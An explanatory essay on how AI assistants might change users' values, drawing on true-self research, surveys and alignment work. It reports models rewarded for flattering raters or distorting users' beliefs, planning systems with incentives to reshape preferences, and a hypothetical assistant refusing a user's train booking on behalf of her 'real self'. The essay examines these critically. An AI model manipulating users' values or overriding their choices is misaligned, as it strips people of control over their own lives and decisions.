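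According to Anthropic, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. Where the potential was moderate or severe, nearly all users asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back on the answers. This differs from the hidden persuasion in the experiments because these users had asked for the AI's judgement.

The search found no actual cases of distorted value judgements. It did find actual distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, including some in which users sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the test for values was very demanding, because the user had to show within a single conversation that they had adopted a value because of the AI, and then express regret or discomfort about it. Someone who realises a month later that an AI talked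 her out of a friendship has little reason to tell the AI. The researchers also found no genuine example on which to check this part of their method, so nobody knows whether it would detect one.

Users generally didn't object to handing over their judgement. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, about 80 per cent received a thumbs-up, and the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The method also flagged some actual cases of distorted values in this set, which users rated well below average. The low ratings are partly due to the method itself, because it counted a case only if the user regretted it.

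The high ratings are some evidence that people like receiving firm moral verdicts, at least at the time. But people choose which conversations to rate, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated an answer that helped them work out their own view. A user may also give a thumbs-up to a conversation that includes a verdict because of its sympathy or good writing.

### How can we tell distortion from learning?

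People often change their moral views for good reasons after a conversation, and Sharma and colleagues don't count this as distortion. They count a change as genuine moral learning if the user thinks about the AI's perspective, works it into their own outlook and feels that the new view represents their values. They also count a change in moral view that results from the AI correcting a factual mistake. Signs of learning include arguing back before reaching a conclusion, feeling clarity or relief, and saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". A person whose values the AI has distorted might instead feel talked into a position that conflicts with their instincts.

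These criteria let users judge their own values, so a company doesn't decide what they ought to believe. But the criteria rely heavily on how users feel after the change. Research on the good-true-self effect suggests that people readily see a change as authentic when they approve of it. People whose values have shifted will tend to judge the change by their new values and approve of it, so a completely successful manipulation could look just like learning. Whether their approval can justify the change is a separate question.

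Discomfort can mislead in the other direction. A man who realises, while talking to an AI, that he has treated his brother unfairly may resent the conversation for weeks. He might rightly say that it went against his instincts, but he may still have learned something true about how he behaves.

If the employer's secret instruction made the manager patient and he was glad of it, his conversations would probably show every sign of genuine learning. To tell the difference, researchers would need facts from outside the conversations, such as what the employer had told the adviser to do and whether the adviser had kept relevant considerations from him. They could also tell him about the instruction and ask whether he still wanted to keep the change. It would be useful to add a similar question to experiments like the one in Hong Kong. Participants could learn which way the chatbot had pushed them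 and then rate the teacher with the ruler one last time.

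## What do the findings predict about public acceptance?

Any answer to this question is an inference, because a search found no experiment in which participants learn that an AI changed someone's values and then say whether the change came from the person's true self. Among the closest studies, Teng and colleagues used a chatbot to shift moral judgements but didn't ask about the true self. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* examines how people see an AI adviser, but not the person it advises.

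Applying the earlier findings to AI requires two assumptions. One is that people judge a change caused by an AI much as they judge Omar's change, which the story left unexplained. The other is that people accept a change more readily when they attribute it to the true self. Nobody has tested either assumption for AI. Riis and colleagues' study of drug taglines comes closest to testing the second.

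### What do people say they accept and want?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). That means only about 70 people rated each use, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. These are the ratings closest to the present subject:

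| Use of AI | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Analysing your personality and suggesting improvements | 4.99 |
| Merging with AI to regain lost physical abilities | 4.36 |
| Deciding your development goals and learning priorities | 4.22 |
| Giving relationship advice that you follow without consulting a human | 3.52 |
| Choosing your career path and major life decisions | 3.29 |
| Giving advice that you follow though no human could understand the reasoning | 3.06 |
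| Giving spiritual guidance | 3.03 |
| Merging with AI to enhance your cognition | 2.70 |
| Deciding who you should vote for | 2.11 |

None of the 100 uses involved an AI changing someone's values or claiming to know a person better than they know themselves. The use most like the manager's adviser, analysing your personality and suggesting improvements, scored highest of these nine. Ratings were generally lower where the AI took over the decision. Spiritual guidance was an exception, scoring well below the midpoint even though it leaves the decision with the user. Seventy-three per cent of the people who rated it called it unnatural.

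Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone and whether it reduced accountability. The share of people who ticked each of these five qualities predicted 91 per cent of the variation in acceptability among the 100 uses. That figure is partly due to people ticking qualities that matched their overall opinion. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 47 per cent.

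Benefit mattered most for personal uses. In the model, a use that 60 per cent of people consider beneficial should score about 1.1 points higher than an otherwise similar use that 20 per cent consider beneficial. The true self was not among the five qualities. Beliefs about it may therefore add little to a forecast of acceptance, or they may affect acceptance through what people find beneficial or unnatural.

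Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who had written a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. Unlike a survey with set questions, these answers can show what people bring up unprompted. The category "influential" covered whether an AI should take positions and try to influence users. Of the 282 people who mentioned this, 265 were against it, 12 were for it and 5 had mixed views. No other trait drew as much opposition. People mostly objected because they wanted to make their own decisions or because they feared bias, which different people described as Western, left-wing or right-wing.

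There are reasons to be cautious about reading this as a firm rejection of value-changing AI. The category covered both AI that tries to influence users and AI that is merely biased, so some of the 265 may have wanted only accurate answers. About four in five respondents didn't mention influence at all, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that such answers record what comes to mind first. Two people coding the same answers also agreed only moderately.

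Some respondents asked for moral influence without calling it that. One wanted the AI to "encourage people to care about others and all life", and another wanted it to guide every human being in a good way. The researchers counted these answers under helpfulness and friendship. The respondents may have seen such encouragement as kindness and used the word "influence" only for pressure towards views they didn't share.

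Some people want AI to change them. When Anthropic interviewed about 81,000 Claude users, 13.7 per cent wanted personal transformation most, with AI as a guide or coach. According to DIGIT, 21.9 per cent of interviewees raised concerns about autonomy and agency. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, Anthropic (2026) found that 56 per cent worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves.

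The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that people sought personal advice, such as whether to leave a relationship, in about 6 per cent of the Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed. People may ask for advice and still object to being influenced, especially if they think they will judge the advice for themselves.

### Five predictions

The table sets out what the research on the true self and on moral technologies suggests about value-changing AI.

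| People should accept the change… | Premise | Weakest step | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| more when they approve of the new values | People credit changes they approve of to the true self | Approval may raise acceptance without any belief about the true self | Many people say they want no influence from AI at all |
| more when someone describes the AI as bringing out what was already there | Enabling taglines made people more interested in drugs for fundamental traits | People may not believe the description | Few Americans trust AI companies |
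| more when the AI works through conversation | People preferred an AI adviser to drugs, implants and gene therapy | Nobody compared the AI with a human mentor or a book | Some AI advice is less acceptable than merging with a machine |
| less when it alters moral traits that nearly everyone values | People treat these traits as central to who someone is | The change may be an improvement | AI help with self-improvement is fairly acceptable |
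| less when the AI claims to know the person better than they do | People think their own morals are unusual | People might resent the same claim from a human | People accept an AI that analyses their personality |

The best support for the prediction about approval comes from research on nudges, policies that steer people's behaviour without changing their incentives or limiting their choices. One example is enrolling employees in a pension plan and letting them opt out. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) described five kinds of nudge to 462 Americans in neutral language. They then added a randomly chosen example that served either a liberal goal, such as getting more poor families to claim food assistance, or a conservative one, such as getting more high earners to claim tax breaks.

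The researchers told participants to put the example aside and judge the method in general, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was. Participants still judged it more favourably when the example suited their politics. The gap was about 0.62 standard deviations for very liberal people and 0.26 for very conservative people. When other participants read about the nudges without an example, politics made no detectable difference.

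People's opinion of a goal affects whether they think the method is manipulative, but none of these experiments concerned anyone's true self. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that instead of judging the method, people answer an easier question, whether they like the goal. If people turn out to accept AI influence more when they approve of the result, this substitution could fully explain it. That prediction is therefore the most likely of the five to come true, but it would be the weakest evidence that beliefs about the true self matter.

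The prediction about bringing something out depends more directly on beliefs about the true self, because the change would be the same under either description. People rated merging with AI to regain a lost ability 1.66 points higher than merging with it to enhance cognition, which loosely fits this prediction. But the two uses also differed in whether they concerned the body or the mind, and people may sympathise more with someone who is ill or injured.

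People's response to the description probably also depends on who gives it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. A user who says the assistant helped her find what she cared about would probably be more convincing than a company that says its assistant brings out people's real values, which might sound like an excuse. The description should also work less well for unwelcome changes, since a man's friends would hardly be reassured to hear that an AI had brought out his hidden cruelty.

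The prediction about conversation rests mainly on the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which every alternative to the AI adviser entered or altered the body. The ratings of AI uses show that conversation isn't enough to make influence acceptable. People rated spiritual guidance and voting decisions below merging with AI to regain lost abilities. Many respondents, in their instructions to an AI, also rejected influence that would have come through conversation. When the purpose is the same, people are probably more willing to accept influence through conversation, but the purpose seems to matter more than the method.

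The prediction about widely shared moral traits is the least certain. There is good evidence that people see these traits as central to identity. But people's reluctance to change fundamental traits with pills did not appear, on average, with brain stimulation. An AI that makes someone more honest changes a trait nearly everyone values in a direction nearly everyone approves of, so two of the predictions conflict. A fair test would compare changes that people approve of equally, such as becoming more honest and becoming a better listener to music.

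When an AI claims to know people better than they know themselves, they may object more to its authority than to its knowledge. People found it fairly acceptable for an AI to analyse their personality, and of the 203 who mentioned customisation in their instructions, only 17 were against it. Ratings fell when the AI chose a career or gave advice that nobody could follow. Elena might therefore accept "you seem uneasy about the slaughter" but not "you will give it up once you understand yourself". This prediction also conflicts with the prediction about bringing something out, because saying that an AI has revealed a person's real values implies that it, or its maker, knew what those values were.

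All five predictions are about what people will say, but an AI that most people call unacceptable could still change their values. People often follow advice from an AI they trust less than a human, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between how people see chatbots that side with the user and how much those chatbots influence them.

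### One assistant and two kinds of change

Suppose a company releases an assistant that helps people think about how they want to live. After a year, some atheist users have started to pray and attend services. Others, who used to deny global warming, now support environmental causes. The company didn't aim for either result, and the assistant used the same methods with both groups. Members of the public then read about these changes.

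Lee and Feldman's stories about political change included both of these changes, although the published averages combine each with three others. If people judge the assistant's users as participants judged the strangers in those stories, their reactions should differ as follows. The numbers are average ratings, out of 9, of how much the change came from the true self.

| Observer | Users who became religious | Users who became environmentalists |
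|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Most likely to call it manipulation (4.89) | Likely to call it growth (6.11) |
| Conservative | Likely to call it growth (6.63) | More doubtful, but still leaning towards growth (5.57) |

By these figures, liberals and conservatives would disagree about three times as much over the religious users (a gap of 1.74 points) as over the environmentalists (0.54 points). The smaller gap probably understates the disagreement about the environment, because the liberal average includes changes with broad appeal, such as becoming generous. On a scale from −100 (fully conservative) to 100 (fully liberal), participants placed the environmental change at 60, further from neutral than any of the other seven changes, and the religious change at −40.

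A rating of 4.89 is also almost exactly neutral, so it doesn't by itself mean that liberals would see manipulation. That conclusion also requires the finding from the nudge experiments that people consider a method more manipulative when it serves a goal they oppose. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) lists as an open question whether political or personal factors affect how people distinguish manipulation by AI from other kinds of influence. The nudge experiments make it likely that political factors do.

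Conservatives' approval of the religious change might weaken once they learn that an AI caused it. Someone can be glad that a neighbour has found faith but think that faith should come from prayer, scripture or a congregation. Most people consider spiritual guidance from an AI unnatural. However, Zheng and colleagues found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, so this objection may be less common among believers than a secular observer would expect.

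Users would probably all call their own change growth, because they would judge it by their new values. Disagreement is more likely within families. A secular woman might say that a machine talked her brother into becoming a churchgoer, but think that her friend's new concern for the climate shows what he was always like.

The company's reputation could divide people further. In another experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 355 Americans read about a law that encouraged automatic enrolment in pension plans. Both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced the law, but participants' judgements of automatic enrolment depended partly on which administration they had read about. The evidence was weaker than in the first experiment, but it suggests that the same assistant might seem more manipulative if it came from a company that people associate with their political opponents.

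A survey that asked only whether AI should influence people's values would probably miss this. Anthropic found that most questions about AI did not divide Americans strongly by party. Opinions about nudges didn't divide strongly by party either, until participants saw what the nudges were for. People who agreed on the general question might disagree once they knew how an assistant was changing its users' values.

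### The missing experiment

An experiment could test several of these predictions at once by varying three things in a short story like those about Omar:

- **The direction of the change:** towards values the participant approves of, or away from them.
- **The cause:** an AI adviser, a human adviser, or the person's own reflection.
- **The person who changes:** the participant or a stranger.

Combining two directions, three causes and two targets gives twelve versions, and each participant would read one. In one version, a stranger who used to shout at his staff becomes patient after six months of weekly conversations with an AI. In the matching versions, he talks to a human mentor or spends the same time each week thinking alone about his conduct. The length of the process and the reasons he considers would have to be the same in all three. Otherwise, people might prefer the human mentor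 only because they imagine longer or deeper conversations.

A separate set of stories should use changes that divide people politically, such as becoming religious. The researchers would need to ask participants about their values a few weeks before they read the stories, so that the questions didn't reveal the study's purpose and the stories couldn't affect the answers.

Participants would then answer three kinds of question:

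- **True-self attribution:** how far the change came from the person's true self, and how far the person is now being true to it. The wording should not define the surface self as whatever someone learned from others.
- **Identity change:** how different the person has become, from 0 to 100, with a separate question about whether he is still the same individual.
- **Acceptance:** how acceptable it is for someone's values to change in this way, and whether the change was growth or manipulation.

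The order of the questions should vary at random, since thinking about someone's true self may affect what people accept. At the end, the researchers could offer participants a real session with an AI adviser to see whether those who call such influence unacceptable also decline the session.

The most informative result would be how the cause of a change affects the gap in true-self attribution between welcome and unwelcome changes. Suppose people credit welcome changes to the true self when someone has reflected alone, but much less when an AI was involved. If a human adviser reduces the gap as much as the AI does, people object to outside influence in general. If only the AI reduces it, they see machines as different. If instead the cause affects acceptance but not true-self attribution, beliefs about the true self can't explain why people object to AI.

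Even a clear link between attribution and acceptance wouldn't show which causes which. A follow-up could tell some participants that the person had always been kind underneath and others that he had not, much as Newman, De Freitas and Knobe did. If the two groups then differed in how much they accepted the same AI-caused change, beliefs about the true self would be affecting acceptance.

The study would have to be large. The effect of approval on true-self ratings is about 0.6 standard deviations, but a difference between an AI and a human adviser might be much smaller. A reasonable aim is to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2 with 90 per cent power, meaning that if the difference is real, the study has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

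$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, usually 5 per cent, and β is the risk of missing a real difference, in this case 10 per cent. The two values of *z* come from the bell curve and are 1.960 and 1.282, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.960 + 1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx \frac{21.02}{0.04} \approx 526$$

Each group therefore needs about 526 people. Landes and colleagues had 189 participants in their first study. With that many people split into two equal groups, researchers would find a difference of 0.2 only about 28 per cent of the time.

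With 526 people for each of the twelve versions, the experiment would need 6,312 participants. That would also be just enough to test whether the gap between welcome and unwelcome changes is 0.2 standard deviations smaller for an AI than for private reflection. This test compares four averages instead of two, so it needs about 1,051 people per average, and combining the stories about oneself with those about strangers would provide 1,052. Testing whether the difference between an AI and private reflection is 0.2 standard deviations larger for oneself than for a stranger would take about four times as many participants, roughly 25,000, so a sensible first study would leave that question for later.

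## Where could these intuitions mislead designers?

Companies already offer assistants that advise people on how to live, and these companies probably won't wait for such an experiment before deciding which changes in their users to encourage. Their designers presumably have the same intuitions about the true self as everyone else. These intuitions can mislead even well-meaning designers, and some of the mistakes are hard to notice because they look like respect for the user.

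### Agreeing with the change

The fictional Mark in the third study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe closely resembles a real man, Mark Pierpont. Knobe wrote about him in the *New York Times* in 2011, and *What is my "true self"?*, a post on an Oxford philosophy blog, discusses the case. Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a "cure". He was gay himself and constantly fought his own desires. Being advised to look deep within and be true to himself would not have helped him decide what to do. According to Knobe, members of the public tend to say that Pierpont's desires show who he really is, whereas most philosophers have identified the self with a person's considered commitments, which would make the preacher the real Pierpont.

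Suppose Pierpont had talked to an AI assistant every evening for a year, then left the ministry and started living openly with a man. A secular design team would probably conclude that he had discovered his true self. If he had instead become firmer in his faith and stopped feeling torn, the same team might start looking for manipulation. A team at a church-run company might have the opposite reactions. Each team would think it had learned something about Pierpont, so neither would feel it was imposing its values. This reasoning is circular. The designers see his true self in the new values because they approve of them, then cite his true self as a reason to approve.

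Designers could reply that someone has to judge which changes are good, and that agreeing with a change doesn't make it bad. The secular team may well be right that Pierpont is better off. If so, their real reason is that gay men do better when they accept their sexuality, and they can defend that openly to people who disagree. Calling the change authentic adds no evidence and makes their judgement harder to challenge. A simple check is to reverse the direction of the change in a transcript, keep the assistant's methods the same, and see whether the team still describes the change the same way.

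The blog post suggests that Pierpont's faith and his desires are both really him, and that he is simply in conflict. If so, which side he should be true to is a moral question, and an assistant could know everything about his true self and still not know which side to support.

### Approval that the change itself produced

Letting users judge for themselves might not help a designer avoid this mistake. Six months after the manager starts using his adviser, the company asks whether he is glad to have become more patient. He says yes, but he is judging the change by values that the adviser gave him.

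The problem is easier to see with invented scores for how good each outcome is for him:

| | By his present values | By the changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him as he is | 10 | 3 |
| Change him | 4 | 12 |

Leaving him alone scores higher on prior endorsement, by 10 to 4, and changing him scores higher on later endorsement, by 12 to 3. Calling the patient man his true self amounts to choosing later endorsement, while calling the present man the real one amounts to choosing prior endorsement. The scores support neither choice, so appealing to a true self picks a measure without justifying it.

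Adding the columns doesn't settle whether to change him either. The totals are 13 for leaving him as he is and 16 for changing him, but only if a point on his later scale is worth as much as a point on his present one. If a later point is worth half as much, the totals become 11.5 and 10, which favors leaving him as he is.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In their model, the AI's actions can alter the person's way of judging outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. In simplified notation, prior and later endorsement correspond to two different goals for the AI:

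$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $R_\theta$ is the score that someone in state of mind $\theta$ would give. The first goal uses the person's initial state of mind, $\theta_0$, and the second uses their final one, $\theta_H$.

A third possibility is to score each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. This sounds fair, and it is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks over time. But suppose the manager's scores are monthly. If the AI leaves him alone, he gives every month a 10. If it changes him, he gives the first month a 4, because he still judges it by his old values, and every later month a 12. After $n$ months the totals are

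$$\text{leave: } 10n \qquad \text{change: } 4 + 12(n-1) = 12n - 8$$

The totals are equal after four months, and from the fifth month on, changing him gives the higher total. A system that plans a year ahead would therefore change him even though he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after entering the second. If the second state gives a higher average score in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause it.

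Making the system plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases users immediately but makes them lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

Chatbots can have a similar incentive. Developers often train them on the judgements of people who compare finished answers, which may reward flattering those people or hiding information from them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred answers with more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In the real conversations they studied, most users who acted on false beliefs that the AI had endorsed kept believing them and expressed no regret.

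Designers can't ignore later approval, because people often learn to value things they could not have appreciated beforehand. Relying on prior endorsement also has problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into a poet's life and keep encouraging him after he came to hate it, because that is what his earlier self wanted. An AI that learns someone's values at a bad time in their life could also keep them in that state. Asking again later might not help, because by then the person may want to stay as they are.

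Later approval is some evidence that a change was good, but it isn't consent. The strength of that evidence depends on how the change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements. When those judgements change, the system should follow some of the changes and ignore others, so its designers need to know what caused them.

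Two more examples from Carroll and colleagues show why the scores can't replace this knowledge. Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more. Diana is tired, scrolling on her phone on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. If it did, she would feel energised and want it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. The two cases have the same scores, yet many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Saying that energetic Diana is her higher self, or that the conspiracy theorist isn't the real Bob, just restates which outcome they prefer. Diana might also have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

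The researchers compare eight possible goals for an AI in this position and find problems with all of them. The most cautious goal allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. It would rule out changing the manager, because by his present values the change scores 4 and leaving him as he is scores 10. The AI could help him if he already wanted to be patient and therefore gave the change at least a 10. But this rule would also forbid the nudge to Diana and any other change a person at first thinks is for the worse.

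Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several limits on how an AI may influence what people want. One of them, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person would still support what happened when judging by the preferences they end up with. On its own, this test uses only the right-hand column of the table. They combine it with other limits, including that the AI must not worsen the factual errors behind someone's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* moves the question from one user to a whole population. This makes later approval even harder to interpret, because if the same assistant has also changed the manager's friends, their approval of the new man is no longer an independent check.

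### Speaking for someone's real self

Designers who are confident that they know a user's true self may start acting against the user on that self's behalf. In the 1969 edition of his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin traces the political form of this danger to the harmless idea of being one's own master. People come to see themselves as split into a higher, "real" self and a lower one that needs discipline. They may then identify the real self with reason, or with something larger than the individual, such as a church or a state. Anyone who claims to speak for the real self can then ignore what the actual person wants, or even use force, and call the result freedom.

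Berlin accepted that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were better informed. But he rejected the further claim that they have therefore already chosen the goal, so nobody is coercing them. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually choose.

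Suppose Elena's assistant refuses to book her January train to the farm because it predicts she will eventually turn against the slaughter. She can dispute the company's reason if it says it overrode her to protect the pigs, but if it says the assistant did what she really wanted, her protest will only seem like evidence that she doesn't know herself yet. Coherent extrapolated volition would carry the same risk if, despite people's continuing objections, the AI acted on what they would want.

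Berlin's warning has little force against most assistants, because they only give advice and people can ignore it. Elena, for example, can close the app. The warning has more force when an AI acts for people, controls what they see, or comes from an employer they can't refuse. People also choose to have their better self overrule their worse one. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, a refusal would follow her own instructions, but the case becomes difficult if she says that she has thought about it and changed her mind.

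The objection would also apply to an AI that changed people's wishes instead of overriding them. Berlin argues that if a tyrant or a "hidden persuader" conditions people to want the life he has designed for them, they may feel free, but he has created the opposite of political freedom. The manager would be in a similar position if his employer had secretly told the adviser to make him gentler, even if he were now grateful. Berlin thought that other goods, such as security, could justify limiting people's freedom, but he said in a 1962 interview, reproduced on a website about his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

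### Does more reflection lead to better values?

Experiments on the true self show that observers expect to find goodness in other people, but not that it is there. Designers who share this expectation may be too confident that an AI that works out what people would want with more knowledge and time will arrive at good values. A cruel man who learned more about his victims' feelings might be moved to stop, or he might learn how to hurt them more.

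Some optimism is reasonable because many bad values depend partly on false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran mention their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories changed what they wanted from their education. Someone who hates a group because of a false rumour might likewise stop hating it after learning the truth. But giving someone the facts won't change them if they already know the facts and don't care.

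To extrapolate someone's values, an AI also has to decide which parts of their behaviour express what they value and which are mistakes. If a man says he wants to stop shouting at his staff and then shouts at them again, he may value patience but have poor self-control, or he may enjoy frightening people and know what he is supposed to say. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work showing that there is no general way to learn people's biases, so designers have to make some assumptions. If they assume that kindness is a value and cruelty is a mistake, the extrapolation will end in kindness because of that assumption.

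They could still defend that assumption as a moral decision, since few people would want an AI to help a cruel man become better at cruelty. But it would be safer to set limits openly, as Giubilini and Savulescu do with their built-in filters, because those limits would still apply if the extrapolation went wrong.

### Is "enabling" just a description?

Enabling taglines made drugs for fundamental traits more appealing, and a company could use the same technique to sell an AI without meaning to deceive anyone. If its marketing team tests slogans and keeps the one that gets the most sign-ups, it may well choose "become the manager you really are" over "become a gentler manager". The AI and its effects would be the same under either slogan, but people who saw the first would be less likely to ask whether they want the change.

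The company could reply that the description is sometimes true. An adviser that points out when an email conflicts with the manager's stated goals is different from one that gives him a new goal. If users care about this difference, enabling language is useful to them, but it is a mistake to use it without checking whether it fits.

Designers could check whether an adviser helps people change in the ways they want by testing it on two managers, one who wants to become gentler and another, whose staff ignore him, who wants to become firmer. The adviser should usually help each manager make the change he wants. If both become gentler, it is probably steering them toward gentleness. But the second manager might have learned that his staff ignore him because he never listens to them, so the designers would have to read the conversations as well as compare the results.

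### What a check on moral traits would miss

People think moral changes alter someone's identity more than other changes do, so a company that wants to protect its users' identities might test only whether its assistant makes them less honest or less kind. Those tests could miss other harms, because judgements about identity are a poor guide to welfare. In the brain transplant study, even a severe disability hardly affected judgements of whether someone was still the same person.

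A test that measures only honesty or kindness could miss changes that matter a great deal. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender system optimised for immediate enjoyment, which shows people more and more short, fast videos until they find it hard to concentrate on anything longer. They also describe an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

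Attachment to an AI is another example. Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of it. Users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly said "I love you", kept files to preserve the AI's identity between sessions, and were distressed at the thought of losing it. A person could become this dependent and remain as honest and kind as before.

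Neither paper measured changes to memories, but an assistant could change those too. Suppose Elena's assistant makes her an album every January and leaves out the pictures of the pig being slaughtered because she seems uneasy about them. After some years she might remember the songs and the sausages much better than the slaughter. Her moral principles would be the same, but she would have lost part of what she needs to judge the tradition, and perhaps some memories of her grandparents.

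A company with limited resources could argue for testing moral traits first, because a user who becomes cruel also harms other people. That harm is a good reason to test for cruelty, whether or not cruelty changes who the user is. The same reasoning supports testing whether an AI leads users to lose friendships or ruins their attention spans, even if everyone agrees that they are still the same people.

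### Why designers should still use the intuitions

Despite these arguments, designers still have reason to consider what people believe about the true self. Although the beliefs are poor evidence about what lies inside a user, they are good evidence about what people fear losing, as people's reasons for refusing enhancement drugs showed. A company would not remove those fears by dismissing them as a philosophical mistake.

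It could also lose legitimacy, meaning that people no longer accept its right to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that people will trust an AI less if it doesn't follow changes in their moral views that they consider legitimate. This is a plausible argument, not an experimental result. If Elena decides after years of thought to give up the slaughter, and her assistant keeps ordering sausage casings every winter, she will reasonably conclude that it doesn't understand her.

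The cases of Bob and Diana give designers another reason to take intuitions seriously. The scores are identical, so designers need another way to tell the two cases apart, and people's reactions can help them decide what to check. Someone who objects to what happens to Bob may be responding to the falsehoods he comes to believe, and someone who approves of the nudge to Diana may assume that she can easily ignore it. Designers can check whether Bob's new beliefs are false and whether Diana can easily ignore the nudge without deciding which Bob or which Diana is real. When people disagree only about who the real person is, as they do about Pierpont, they are probably disagreeing about values, and the company should not present one side as a fact about the user.

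### What can four safeguards do?

Designers could ask for consent in advance, disclose the system's goal, make changes reversible, or have people with opposing values review the system. A search found no experiment that compares these safeguards for value-changing AI, so the comparison below is based on argument.

| Safeguard | Mistakes it helps to prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Counting later approval as permission; overriding users in the name of their real selves | Misleading descriptions; consent that rests on bad or mistaken values |
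| Disclosure | Enabling language that hides the system's aims | Influence that works on people who know about it; approval that the change produced |
| Reversibility | Trapping users in new values, tastes or attachments | Users who no longer want to go back |
| Review by people who disagree | Mistaking agreement for authenticity; assuming that extrapolation ends in good values | The user's own permission; harms that no reviewer thinks to look for |

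Prior consent works best when it covers the direction of the change as well as the use of the adviser. The manager might agree to "support with difficult conversations" without realising he has agreed to become gentler. Consent can also become less meaningful if the company renews it every month, because each time he would be judging by values that the previous month had altered. He could approve every small step and end up with values he would have rejected at the start. To make this easier to notice, the company could ask him to write down at the beginning what he wants to keep, and show him the note later. He could still disagree with it, which matters because people like Derek can consent to something and then hate it.

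Disclosure would have exposed the employer's secret instruction, but the experiments on persuasion suggest that disclosure weakens influence without stopping it. It also comes too late if the manager learns of the instruction only after he has come to value patience, because by then he may be glad his employer gave it.

Deleting an assistant doesn't restore the user's old values. A pause of a few weeks might be more useful, because some influence fades without reinforcement, as some of the effect of the slanted conversations about social media did. A pause would work for Bob if, as the researchers assume, he returns to his natural state once the AI stops influencing him, but not if he had made new friends who shared his theories. The company would also need to ask users about the change both before the pause and at the end of it, and help those who wanted their old values back.

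Review by people who disagree would be most useful in a case like Pierpont's. A panel of evangelical and secular reviewers probably wouldn't agree on who he really is, and they shouldn't try to decide it for him. But if half the panel sees growth and the other half sees manipulation, the designers learn that their own description of the change depends on their values. The panel shouldn't be able to veto a user's change, because then nobody could change in a way that some reviewer disliked.

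All four safeguards could be in place and still miss a shorter attention span or a growing dependence on the assistant, unless someone measures these things directly. One of the limits proposed by Kanwal and Tran is broader, because it applies to preferences of every kind. It compares a person's preferences at each time $t$ with what they would have been without the system, or with some other baseline, such as a human tutor. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

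$$\Delta_t \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

They intend $\delta$ to limit the speed of change and $B$ to limit the total, but as written, the first condition limits only how far the person is from the baseline at any moment. The AI could therefore move them the whole permitted distance in a day. The second condition adds up the distance over time, so a change keeps adding to the total for as long as it lasts. Suppose the manager now scores 6 out of 10 on patience and would have scored 3 without the adviser. The distance is 3 every week, so the total reaches 156 after a year, even if he stopped changing long ago. A swing of 7 points that lasted two weeks would add only 14. Limiting how much the distance grows from one week to the next would be closer to what they want.

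Designers would also have to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a person with how they would have turned out without the intervention is unsuitable when they are already heading towards addiction or violence. If the manager's temper was getting worse before he started using the adviser, a rule that kept him close to the man he would otherwise have become would not help his staff.
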